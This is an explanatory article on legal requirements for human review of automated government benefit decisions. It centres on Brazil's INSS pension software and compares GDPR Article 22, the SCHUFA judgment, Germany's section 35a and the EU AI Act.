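# Mandatory human review of automated government decisions, with Brazil's law and bills

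## What a human review requirement is

A human review requirement is a legal rule that a person, not only a computer program, must make, confirm or re-examine a decision. Lawmakers apply it mainly to governments, which now use software to grant and refuse benefits, pick people for investigation and rank cases. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills. Brazil has debated its own version since 2018, when Congress passed the general data protection law (LGPD).

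### One refused pension

In February 2025 Josélia de Brito, a 55-year-old former sugarcane worker from the north-east of Brazil, claimed her retirement pension through Meu INSS, the app of the national social security institute (INSS). She cannot read, so her daughter had been filing her claims. The system identified her as a man and instantly refused the claim. Brazilian law lets women in rural work retire at 55 and men at 60, so the error was probably enough to cause the refusal. According to Rest of World's *Brazil's AI-powered social security app is wrongly rejecting claims* (2025), de Brito had a contact at the national confederation of agricultural workers, and her case went straight to INSS directors. They found and corrected the mistake, and INSS approved the pension in March.

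A person eventually looked at the claim, but only because the claimant knew someone. At what points could a legal rule have required a person to look at it?

INSS's *Automação da análise dos requerimentos de benefícios* (2026), a report by the institute's internal auditors, describes how a claim is processed. The claimant answers questions on a form and can attach documents. Software compares the answers with government databases and flags features of the case that matter for the outcome. It then asks for more documents, passes the claim to an official, grants it, or refuses it. Nicolás and Sampaio's *Balancing efficiency and public interest* (2024) lists many benefits besides rural pensions on the same platform, including survivors' pensions, maternity pay, benefits for prisoners' families, and assistance for elderly and disabled people. An official could have checked de Brito's claim before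 the refusal went out, or someone could have checked it afterwards, either on INSS's initiative or at her request.

### Automated decisions and human oversight

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, using either fixed rules or a model trained on data. INSS uses both. One of its tools runs a scripted action whenever a claim matches a scenario that staff have defined, while another uses machine learning to group pending claims and find new scenarios to automate. The claimant cannot tell which method was used, and for most purposes the difference matters little, because a refusal is just as final whether it comes from a fixed rule applied to a wrong database entry or from a bad statistical prediction.

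Under INSS's rulebook, a claim counts as automated if software replaces the official in at least one stage of the analysis. A solely automated decision is a narrower category, in which no human had a real influence on the outcome. De Brito's instant refusal looks like a clear case. The distinction matters because some laws apply only to solely automated decisions. The European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR), for example, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing".

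Human review is most needed when a decision hurts someone. An adverse decision refuses, reduces or withdraws something, or imposes a burden. The affected person is the one whose rights or interests the decision touches. Many people claim pensions they have not yet earned, and correctly refusing them is still an adverse decision. A wrongful denial is the refusal of a claim that met the legal conditions.

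Human oversight is any arrangement in which people watch, approve, correct or stop an automated system. Green uses the term more narrowly, for human judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, and excludes public task forces and other ways of governing algorithms as a whole. The wider sense is more useful here because an audit of INSS's software is a form of oversight, even though the auditors may never reopen de Brito's file. Human review is a form of oversight that deals with individual cases.

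### Three forms of review

Under prior approval, a human must make or confirm a decision before it takes effect. The software would have prepared a refusal of de Brito's claim, but the refusal would not have taken effect until an official signed it. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI systems. An error that the official catches never reaches the claimant. However, staff must spend time on every case the rule covers, including the many that the software got right, and everyone in the queue waits longer.

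Prior approval also depends on the official checking the system's output. An official who confirms hundreds of correct refusals may develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An override is a human's departure from what the system recommended or decided. It can save a valid claim from refusal or replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

In automatic review, a decision takes effect at once and a human then re-examines it without anyone having to ask. INSS might send an official all automatic refusals within a week, or only those in which the software found a conflict between the form and a database. De Brito would have received her refusal and might have received a correction soon after. She would still have gone without the money in between, which is the weakness of reviewing a decision after it takes effect. If the agency reviews only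 some refusals, the protection also depends on how it selects them. Selecting only cases with conflicting records would miss those in which every record repeats the same error.

Review on request means that a human re-examines a decision when the affected person asks. Where the GDPR permits solely automated decisions, it generally provides a version of this by giving the person a right to obtain human intervention and to contest the outcome. This is the cheapest form of review for an agency because most people do not ask. To ask, a person has to learn of the refusal, understand it, suspect that it is wrong and know where to complain. Rest of World reports that nearly 15% of people in rural Brazil could not read in 2022, three times the urban rate, so the people most exposed to errors in farm-work records are also among the least likely to ask.

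A single law can combine these types of review. It might require human approval before an agency withdraws a benefit that someone is living on, human review of every refusal, and review on request for other decisions.

### Appeals and lawsuits

People could contest pension refusals long before INSS automated anything, and one might wonder why they need a separate right of review at all.

An ordinary appeal asks another body to decide the claim again, whether a person or a machine decided it first. Appeals against INSS go to the social security appeals council (CRPS), which is not part of INSS. Claimants file them through the same Meu INSS app and, according to INSS figures, wait an average of 278 days for an answer. If they win, INSS then has to carry out the council's decision. *Previdência quer concessão automática de benefício após recurso favorável do INSS* (Tomazelli, 2026) reports that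 the social security ministry wants to automate that step to speed up payment.

Human review is narrower than an appeal. Someone with access to the file, usually inside the agency that made the decision, checks whether the data were right and whether the software applied the proper rule to this person. Correcting the sex in de Brito's record hardly needs a council and nine months. But a council outside the agency has less reason to defend the agency's work, so quick review is a poor reason to take the appeal away. A government could say that its appeals council consists of people and that it therefore already offers human review on request. That is hard to refute on the wording alone. The better reply is that a remedy that takes most of a year does little for someone who needs the pension to live on.

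A refused claimant can also file a new claim after 30 days, according to the regional news site Anota Manaus. A new claim is not a review, and it may go through the same software with the same wrong record.

A court case moves the dispute from the administration to a judge, who can order INSS to pay. Brazil's constitution forbids any law that would keep a violation of rights from the courts, so people can still sue whatever a review law provides. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, but they have become the normal way to get some benefits. According to INSS data cited by an interviewee of Anota Manaus, 90% of grants of special retirement, the pension for people who worked in harmful conditions, come through the courts.

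### Why decisions by the state are different

Brazilian public law places duties on the administration that private firms mostly do not have, partly because people often cannot go elsewhere for what the state provides. De Brito could apply only to the INSS, because the law obliges most workers to belong to the general social security scheme and that institute alone decides what they get from it. If a shop refuses to sell someone a phone on credit, the customer can try another shop. The first shop needs no statute authorising the refusal, although consumer and anti-discrimination law set limits.

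Article 37 of Brazil's constitution lists legality first among the principles of public administration. This means that an agency needs a legal basis for what it does, so it may refuse a pension only on grounds that the law provides. A programmer who adds or simplifies a condition in the software can change those grounds without anyone voting on the change.

The agency must also give reasons for its decision. The federal administrative procedure act of 1999 (Law 9.784) requires explicit, clear and consistent reasons for an act that denies a right. The internal rules of INSS, the social security agency, add that the decision must name the legal requirements that the claimant did or did not meet. The INSS auditors found letters that fell well short of this. Some told people who had claimed a survivor's pension that their documents did not prove a stable union with the deceased, although the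 automatic routine does not analyse documents. A claimant who believes such a letter will look for better documents that no one will read. The 1999 act expressly lets agencies reproduce standard reasons by "mechanical means" in cases of the same kind, as long as this does not harm anyone's rights, but the reason given must be the real one.

Administrative hearings seldom take place in a courtroom. The 1999 act gives people the right to make their case and submit documents before the decision, and obliges the agency to consider them. One file in the INSS audit shows how automation can make this right ineffective even when every formal step is followed. A representative claimed a survivor's pension for an 11-year-old child. The representative seems to have answered the form's question "What is your relationship with the deceased?" for himself or herself, choosing "child over 21". The software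 refused the claim, although the child's age was in the file.

In 2026 the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for questions of federal statute, ruled on how INSS, the social security agency, decides benefit claims. *STJ reforça regra para análise de benefícios pelo INSS* (Azevedo, 2026) reports that INSS must let claimants complete their evidence before it refuses a claim that is fit for analysis, even when the decision is automated. *STJ limita atrasados do INSS na Justiça e libera concessão de benefício* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) dates the judgment to 9 September and says it allows automated systems to grant benefits.

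Finally, someone has to answer for the decision. The 1999 act requires the responsible authority to sign the acts of a proceeding and forbids it to renounce the powers the law gives it. With an automatic refusal, it is less clear who is responsible. It could be the director of benefits, the team that wrote the rule, or nobody in particular. A named reviewer with the power to change the outcome would answer for the cases he or she reviews.

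None of these duties explicitly requires a human to examine every claim, and Article 37 also requires impersonality and efficiency, which can weigh against such review. An INSS spokesperson defended the system to Rest of World, saying it follows clear rules and does not act arbitrarily. Green describes the same tension wherever officials apply policy to individuals. Officials should treat everyone alike, which favours fixed rules, but they should also respond to each person's circumstances, which requires discretion. More of one tends to mean less of the other. Software is good at applying rules consistently but poor at responding to individual circumstances, and lawmakers turn to human review in the hope of getting both.

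### The Brazilian institutions and the path of a bill

A handful of Brazilian bodies come up again and again in this subject:

- INSS decides claims for pensions and other social security benefits, and administers the assistance benefit for poor elderly and disabled people. Dataprev, a state-owned company, built its app.
- ANPD, the data protection authority, enforces the LGPD against companies and public bodies alike.
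- CGU, the federal controller, audits the executive from within. It reported on INSS's automation in 2023.
- TCU, the audit court, examines federal bodies from outside the executive and assists Congress. Despite its name it is not part of the judiciary. Andrade (2026), in *Maioria das aposentadorias já é negada de forma automática*, reports that TCU gave INSS, the ministry and Dataprev 180 days to change the way they automate decisions.
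- The Senate is the upper house of Congress, with three members for each state and for the Federal District.
- The Chamber of Deputies is the lower house, where the number of seats for each state depends on its population.

An ordinary bill must pass both houses of Congress. One house votes first, and the other then revises the bill. If the revising house approves it unchanged, the bill goes to the president. If the revising house rejects it, the bill fails. If the revising house amends it, the bill returns to the first house, which can accept or reject the amendments but cannot write new ones. The president then has 15 working days to sign the bill or veto all or part of it, and Congress can override a veto with an absolute majority of deputies and of senators. Bill 2338/2023, the main proposal on artificial intelligence, began in the Senate, which passed it in December 2024, so the Senate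 must vote on any changes the Chamber makes.

### How much AI the Brazilian state uses

The best broad figure comes from Cetic.br's *TIC Governo 2025* (2026), a survey for CGI.br, the committee that steers internet policy in Brazil. Cetic.br, the committee's research centre, published the main results in July 2026. Interviewers telephoned federal and state bodies in the executive, the legislature, the judiciary and the public prosecution service between July 2025 and April 2026, and 576 answered, a response rate of 74%.

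Cetic.br's survey table *Órgãos públicos federais e estaduais, por uso de tecnologias de inteligência artificial* shows that 59% of federal and state public bodies had used some AI technology in the previous 12 months. The share was 94% among courts and other judicial bodies and 55% in the executive, which runs the benefit agencies. It was 70% among federal bodies and 58% among state ones. Among city governments, which Cetic.br counted separately, it was 27%.

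These are percentages of organisations that reported any use of AI. A body that transcribes its meetings with speech recognition counts towards the 59%, even if it uses no software in its decisions about people. The most common purpose was to improve internal operations (44% of all federal and state bodies), just ahead of improving public services (42%). About a quarter used AI to oversee public spending, for instance in audits and fraud detection. The figure can also miss automated decisions, because an agency that refuses claims by simple fixed rules may not think of its software as AI. Nor does it measure how many decisions are automated. INSS software refused 280,231 claims in the first half of 2025, but an agency of that size counts as one organisation, the same as a small state office with a chatbot.

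## Which decisions the requirement covers

Lawmakers who require human review have to settle which decisions trigger it. They can ask how much of the decision a machine made, how serious its effect is, and what kind of software produced it. Small differences in wording change the answer, and five cases from an imaginary benefits agency make those differences easier to see:

- Automatic refusal: software refuses a pension and no official sees the claim, as happened to Josélia de Brito.
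- Automatic underpayment: software grants the pension but pays too little, because the database lacks some years of contributions.
- Fraud flag: software marks a pensioner as a possible fraud, and the mark starts an inquiry.
- Risk score: software puts a number on the file, and an official decides the claim with that number in view.
- Mass sign-off: software prepares the decisions and one official signs 300 of them in an eight-hour day, which leaves 96 seconds for each.

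### How automated the decision must be

Article 22 of the GDPR sets the best-known threshold. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Brazil's data protection law also uses the word "solely", as Furtado explains in *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions*. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the credit agency in the case, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

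The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may decide by software alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will normally need such a law. Article 22 names human intervention as a minimum safeguard only for contracts and consent, but in SCHUFA the Court said that an authorising law must also at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch data protection authority's advice on tax and benefits software, leaves national lawmakers slightly more room but treats the same minimum as normal for public bodies. So a European government can automate refusals, but it should expect to offer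 review on request. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as the health records used in disability benefit decisions.

Article 22 may yet change. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that a package of amendments to EU digital law included a proposal to weaken the article, but an early compromise draft among member states dropped it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. The original text still applies because three-way negotiations with the other EU institutions come next, as White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports.

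The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that calculates how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. The company gave her the score and roughly described its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

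If that defence had worked, Article 22 would have been easy to escape, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender could have said that its own staff made it. The Court instead checked whether there was a decision, whether it was solely automated, and whether it had a legal or similarly significant effect. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the doubtful part was whether a score is a decision. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability about someone. SCHUFA's scoring met the second condition because it was automated profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Court based the third condition on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Producing a score is therefore already an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it.

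The Court supported its conclusion by arguing that the safeguards would not apply to the company that calculated the score if the score were treated as mere preparation. OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no decision, and the lender generally would not have known how the score worked.

A public agency often both calculates a score and uses it, so the problem of missing information mostly disappears, but the risk of evasion remains because the agency can still call the score preparation and the official's signature the decision. In a 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government accepted that after SCHUFA, preparatory steps can count as automated decision-making. Regulators have meanwhile applied the judgment to private scoring. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*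 reports that in September 2025 Austria's data protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating one complainant's scores and passing them on for use in automated decisions, unless that person consents.

Read literally, "solely" covers the automatic refusal and the automatic underpayment, since no official was involved in either. It leaves out the risk score and the mass sign-off, where a person takes the last step. Ireland's Data Protection Commission comes close to this reading in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, which describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention". An agency could avoid such a rule by hiring someone to click "confirm" on each decision, which would result in a mass sign-off.

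The SCHUFA judgment makes it harder to avoid the requirement by having an official sign each automated decision. If officials follow the score in nearly every case, the score may count as the decision even though an official signs it. The same reasoning should extend to an official who accepts hundreds of outputs a day. But the Court set no percentage, and someone has to find out how often officials depart from the output. That information would be in the agency's records, if it keeps them. The agency could also have staff override the output in a few unimportant cases to lower the agreement rate. Even a high rate doesn't show that officials fail to check the output, because officials who carefully check a very accurate system will also nearly always agree with it.

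The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens looks instead at what the official knows. In its view, a decision is still fully automated if the official who signs it does not know how the selection rule works. Under this test, the requirement would cover many decisions that officials approve in bulk, without any need for statistics. What else makes an official's involvement real is a larger question.

Lawmakers could drop "solely" and cover decisions that are "wholly or partly" automated. INSS's rulebook already counts automated claims this way. That wording covers all five cases and removes most of the incentive to add a token human. But it also covers a claim on which software read one document and an official did everything else. An agency would then have a strong reason to do the least review the law allows in each case, or to argue that its software only "assists" officials.

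### How serious the effect must be

A legal effect is a change in someone's legal position. Refusing a pension, setting a tax bill and imposing a fine all have legal effects, whatever the sum involved. "Similarly significant" effects include practical consequences, which are much harder to judge. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens summarises European data protection guidance as covering decisions that could considerably affect people's circumstances, behaviour or choices, or that have lasting effects. The most extreme of these decisions could exclude people or discriminate against them. The authority also draws on two Dutch appeal judgments of 2023 about the taxi platforms Ola and Uber, in which automated decisions influenced how much drivers earned or involved serious accusations that could lead them to lose a taxi licence.

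One Austrian case offers only weak support for the view that a small effect can count as significant. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how a mobile operator refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. Her case reached the EU's Court of Justice as one about automated decisions, and the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The ruling did not address how serious it was to lose a cheap phone contract.

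Another Austrian case concerns an automated decision that gave customers worse terms without refusing them outright. An online retailer accepted orders from customers with poor credit scores but automatically withdrew the options to pay by invoice or in instalments, according to CADE's *Austrian Supreme Court asks EU’s top court to clarify rules*. Austria's Supreme Court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice in August 2025 (Oberster Gerichtshof, *Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing*, 2025).

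The automatic underpayment resembles this, but it also has a clear legal effect because it fixes what the agency owes, so it passes Article 22's test. A law that offers review only of "refusals" would probably not cover it, since the agency's records show a grant. Unlike someone who is refused, a pensioner who receives 80% of the right amount may never find out that something went wrong. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reads Article 22 as covering favourable decisions too, because the test is whether that type of decision could seriously affect people. It also wants agencies to program their systems to detect claimants' apparent mistakes when they disadvantage the claimants themselves, not only when they cost the state money. That would help with some underpayments, but not where the agency's own database is incomplete and nothing in the claim looks odd.

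The fraud flag is the hardest of the five cases under this test. A flag changes nobody's legal position. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks that people are not normally significantly affected by an ordinary, foreseeable check, even if it takes time and effort, or by a higher chance that real errors are found. It takes a different view of an unannounced home visit triggered only by the software, a flag that the agency automatically shares with other authorities, or a flag that makes the person a target again in later years. So the seriousness of a flag depends on what the agency does with it. If the agency suspends payments while it investigates, the pensioner loses an income before the investigation has established anything.

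This gives an agency a reason to describe its flags as a way of sorting work. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025) covers Dutch public bodies that use automated risk selection. A considerable share of them saw no link between selecting a case for attention and the later assessment, because they believed officials handle a selected file no differently. That may be true, but the researchers did not examine the tools in use, and some bodies were still working out which tools they had. Only 42% of the 86 bodies approached answered the main questionnaire, so the researchers call their findings indicative. The interviews with eleven bodies are probably better evidence.

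Official advisers also disagree. Drouen and colleagues recount that the Dutch state's lawyer thought in 2024 that automated risk selection could probably count as automated decision-making under Article 22. Later that year the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded that agencies need no special law for risk selection, provided that any consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. The government conceded in written answers to the Tweede Kamer (2025) that the norms were not yet settled. In August 2025 the authority sent a follow-up letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), urging the tax office to draw up a plan for testing its selection tools against Article 22.

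Lawmakers can reduce this uncertainty by listing the rights or services that matter, such as social security, health care, schooling and housing. Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 takes a related approach with its list of high-risk systems. With a list, an agency can tell in advance whether the duty applies, without debating how seriously a home visit affects a pensioner. But the wording of the list can leave gaps. A list that names "access to social security" plainly covers the automatic refusal, but it covers an underpayment only if "access" includes receiving the right amount, and it may not cover the fraud flag unless it also names investigations. An agency can then avoid the duty by describing its system in terms that fall outside the list, such as "workload management" for a tool that picks people to investigate. A general clause handles unforeseen uses better, but the agency makes the first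 judgment about its own system, and most people will never challenge that judgment. Lawmakers can combine the two by listing examples and keeping the general clause for everything else.

### What kind of software counts

A law limited to "AI systems" might not cover the refusal de Brito received, because software can check her age and sex against the pension rules without a learned model. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system by its ability to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. Under a law with that definition, de Brito's right to a reviewer could depend on the kind of software used to refuse her.

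There are decent reasons to treat fixed rules more leniently, since an auditor can read them and one correction fixes every later case. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, argues that agencies may not use a selection rule whose criteria nobody can properly test, such as the weights in a neural network, because the people it selects could not defend themselves in court. Dutch law lifts Article 22's prohibition for decisions by administrative bodies unless they rest on profiling. The legislature reasoned that a human adds nothing where the law leaves little room for judgment, giving child benefit as an example. The authority accepts the exemption but objects that the same law leaves each agency to design its own safeguards. It considers that part invalid under EU law, so the safeguards have to come from other legislation.

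Profiling does not always involve machine learning, however. Suppose a program selects every claim above a certain amount. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens does not consider this profiling if the law sets a different rate above that amount, since the program is applying the law to an established fact. It is profiling if the program selects those claims because people who claim more are thought to make more errors, even though the code could be identical. A fraud flag based on ten handwritten rules would therefore count as profiling, which seems right. An automatic refusal based on a statutory age would not, nor would most underpayments. Excluding these decisions is a problem because the "established fact" may be a database error.

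A law that covers only AI also gives agencies a reason to hide the learned part of a system. An agency could train a model on past cases, copy the results into a points table and run the table as ordinary software. The line between AI and ordinary software could also blur without any intent to evade the law. INSS pairs machine learning with scripted actions, so oversight might apply to the tool that finds scenarios to automate but not to the script that refuses people.

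Wording such as "automated processing" avoids this problem because it covers both fixed rules and learned models. A draft law on the Austrian Parliament's website takes the same approach. It deals with fully automated written decisions, and it describes a chatbot as a system that sometimes, but not necessarily, uses artificial intelligence. Lawmakers who want stricter duties for learned models can add them without exempting other automated systems.

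### Germany's section 35a

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* reproduces, lets an agency issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, as when an agency "may" waive a repayment. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether a condition is met, such as whether a candidate is suited to a public post.

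*§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* applies the rule to broadcasting fees. It lets the regional broadcaster issue fee notices fully automatically, provided that there is no discretion or margin of assessment. A notice demanding a fixed fee fits this condition well, but a decision about whether hardship justifies an exception would not.

Article 22 lets national law authorise automation in any field, provided that the law includes safeguards. Section 35a is stricter because it excludes whole types of decision. But it would have done little for de Brito. The pension age leaves no room for judgment, so a country with a rule like section 35a could authorise software to refuse claims like hers. The amount of a pension is usually a matter of calculation as well, so software could also issue the underpayment. A test based on discretion protects people whose circumstances the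 rule-makers did not foresee, but not people whose records are wrong.

Section 35a does not cover the three remaining cases either. A fraud flag is normally an internal step, not an administrative act. The risk score and the mass sign-off both end with an official, so the act is not entirely automatic. An agency could use a token signature here, just as it could under a literal reading of "solely". Lawmakers can also avoid the section's limit by replacing "serious hardship" with an income limit, which requires no judgment, so software may decide. That can make decisions more predictable, but a person just above the limit then has no official to persuade that large medical bills are causing hardship.

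### Comparing the wordings

Lawmakers often combine these tests, and each added test narrows the duty. A law that covers solely automated decisions made by AI systems about listed rights applies only to decisions that pass all three tests. An automatic refusal based on a fixed rule fails the AI test, and a machine-learned risk score that an official signs off may fail the "solely" test. The table considers each wording separately and assumes that the law's other requirements are met. For section 35a, "yes" means that its two conditions apply.

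| Wording | Automatic refusal | Automatic underpayment | Fraud flag | Risk score | Mass sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Solely automated", read literally | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
| "Solely automated", as in SCHUFA | Yes | Yes | If the flag itself has a serious effect | If officials draw strongly on it | If officials accept nearly everything |
| "Wholly or partly automated" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
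| "Legal or similarly significant effects" | Yes | Yes | If it leads to intrusive or repeated checks, or other bodies receive it | If it largely settles the claim | Yes |
| "Refusals" | Yes | No | No | Only for refused claims | Only for refused claims |
| A list naming "access to social security" | Yes | Doubtful | Only if the list also names investigations | Yes | Yes |
| "AI systems" | Not with fixed rules | Not with fixed rules | Not with fixed rules | Not with fixed rules | Not with fixed rules |
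| "Based on profiling" | Not if it applies a statutory condition | Usually not | Yes | Yes | Depends on the software |
| Section 35a | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

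## What counts as human review

When one official signs 300 prepared refusals in a day, each claimant has formally received a human decision, even if no one reviewed the claims. Many laws rely on a single adjective, such as "meaningful", to distinguish actual review from a signature.

The definition of human review can matter twice in the same case. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's technology office for local government, describes two roles for human review. It can keep a decision from counting as "solely automated", and if the decision does count, the affected person can ask for it. A loose definition suits the agency in both roles, because a weak check beforehand can take the case outside the special rules and a weak check afterwards takes little work. But if an official's signature counts as real involvement, the claimant may have no right to a second look.

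### Six conditions of a real review

A review is real if the reviewer's findings can change the result. The reviewer needs the power to change it, competence, access to the file and to the grounds for the system's output, enough time, independence from the first decision, and their own reasons. The European, British and Canadian rules each require only some of these.

An official who notices that Josélia de Brito's record lists her as a man cannot help her without the power to change the record or the refusal. Even formal power may not be enough. If reviewers can only send a claim back for processing, the software will read the same record and refuse the claim again. Managers may also mark down staff who often override the system. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wanted reviewers to have the authority to override the output and to be confident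 that nobody would penalise them for doing so, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

A competent reviewer needs to know both the law and the software. Any official who handles rural pensions knows that women can retire at 55, but fewer may know which answers on the online form people tend to misread. A reviewer who knew the form might have guessed why someone had chosen "child over 21" in the claim for the 11-year-old, while one who knew only pension law might have confirmed the refusal. An agency can meet a training requirement on paper with an hour's online course. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart as proof of competent oversight, although such a chart shows who reports to whom and little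 about what they know.

Access matters because a reviewer who sees only the output will often have no reason to disagree. Suppose de Brito's reviewer saw a screen that read "male, aged 55, minimum age 60, refuse". Even a careful reviewer would agree, since 55 is less than 60. To find the error, the reviewer needs the identity document in her file and the system's ground for refusing, which was based on the sex recorded in a database. The reviewer needs both because someone with only the file might read a hundred pages about farm work without checking the database entry, while someone with only the ground would have nothing to compare the entry with.

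Time is the easiest condition to neglect. An official with full powers, good training and every document can still read almost none of the file in 96 seconds. The time needed depends on the case. Correcting a wrongly recorded sex may take a few minutes, but reconstructing twenty years of undocumented farm work takes far longer. Average review times can also mislead, because a reviewer who spends an hour on a few hard files and seconds on the rest will still have a respectable average. LOTI wants reviews to be "timely", but a review can be prompt without giving the official enough time to examine the case.

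Independence means that reviewers should not check their own work. This is hard to arrange with software, because the people who wrote the rules and the managers who approved them also helped make the first decision. The rule-writers know the system best and have the most reason to believe it is right, so an agency that wants competent reviewers may tend to choose the least independent ones. Assigning a different official formally meets the condition, but achieves little if that official reads the system's refusal first and then looks only for grounds to support it, which automation bias makes more likely. Moving the review outside the agency would solve much of this, but the review would then resemble an ordinary appeal, with the same delays.

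Finally, the reviewer should give his or her own reasons. Having to write down why a claimant fails a requirement makes it harder to skip the requirement, and it gives the claimant something specific to dispute. Choosing "file reviewed, decision confirmed" from a drop-down menu does neither. Varied wording is no longer strong evidence of review, since a language model can write a different paragraph for each claimant. A reason is more convincing if it mentions a fact that was not in the system's output. The ICO said in 2019 that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. On that view, reviewers may agree with an accurate system most of the time, as long as they can show that they made this assessment.

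These conditions have to hold in every case, especially when the decision is adverse. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example from recruitment. A hiring manager weighs the score, profile and answers of the candidate who gets the job, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. The manager has reviewed only the first application. A benefits agency could easily do the same, because auditors ask about money paid out wrongly, so an official may read a file more carefully before paying than before refusing.

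### Design duties, staffing duties and individual rights

A law can make different people responsible for these conditions. A design duty requires the maker to build a system that someone can understand, correct and stop. A staffing duty requires the agency to put capable people in charge of oversight. An individual right lets the affected person demand that someone look at her case.

An override function, trained reviewers and a legal right to human intervention can each exist without the others. A program may have a well-designed override function that the agency has told nobody to use. An agency may employ well-trained reviewers who choose which files to open, so a claimant cannot make them open hers. A claimant may also have a right to human intervention under a law that doesn't specify who will respond, so the person who does may see only four facts about her case.

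The differences matter most when something goes wrong. If the software lacks an override, a regulator can pursue the maker, but that takes time and may not help people the system has already refused. A claimant with an individual right can act on her own case at once if she knows about the right, but her success will not oblige the maker to fix the software for everyone else.

### The European guidelines on Article 22

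Article 22 of the GDPR mainly gives individuals a right, and the organisation that makes the decision, here the agency, must honour it. The article does not specify what a human must do. Most of the detail comes from guidelines that European data protection authorities agreed among themselves.

Under the guidelines, an agency cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an official routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. A review after the decision must include a thorough assessment of the data and of anything new that the affected person has supplied. The requirement to consider new information would have helped de Brito, because a reviewer who had to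 consider her identity document could hardly have missed the mistake.

The guidelines therefore cover power, competence and much of access. They have no rule on how much time a reviewer needs, whether the reviewer may come from the team that wrote the rules, or whether the reviewer must write separate reasons. They suggest, as good practice, that the decision itself include a link to an appeals process, with agreed timescales and a named contact. Under the guidelines, agencies should also record in their data protection impact assessments how far humans are involved and at what stage, which at least gives a regulator a claim to check.

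If an agency does not provide human intervention or the other safeguards Article 22 requires, the affected person can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. The authority can order changes or ban the processing, but national law determines whether it can fine a public body. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could interpret "solely" differently.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the maker of a high-risk system, called the provider, and the organisation that uses it, called the deployer. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits.

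The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended to July 2026, requires the maker to design a system that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The maker can build these measures in or specify measures for the agency to carry out. The system must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. A warning at the top of the screen might satisfy that, although people can know about a bias and still have it. Article 14 does not require anyone to examine any particular decision, so a compliant system could refuse thousands of people while a trained official watches a dashboard.

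The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time, but the article also leaves the agency free to organise its own resources, so it sets no caseload or number of staff. The agency must tell people when a system on the high-risk list makes or helps make decisions about them. It must also keep the system's logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. That minimum may be too short for benefit disputes, because an appeal that took 278 days, the Brazilian average, would outlast it.

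Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, an affected person can ask the agency to explain what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have had a legal or similarly significant effect that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The AI Act does not let her demand that a human re-examine the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR does, but only if the decision was solely automated. So if an agency refuses a claim partly because of an AI score, and an official genuinely considered the decision, these two laws give the claimant a right to an explanation but not to a second review. National appeals may provide that review.

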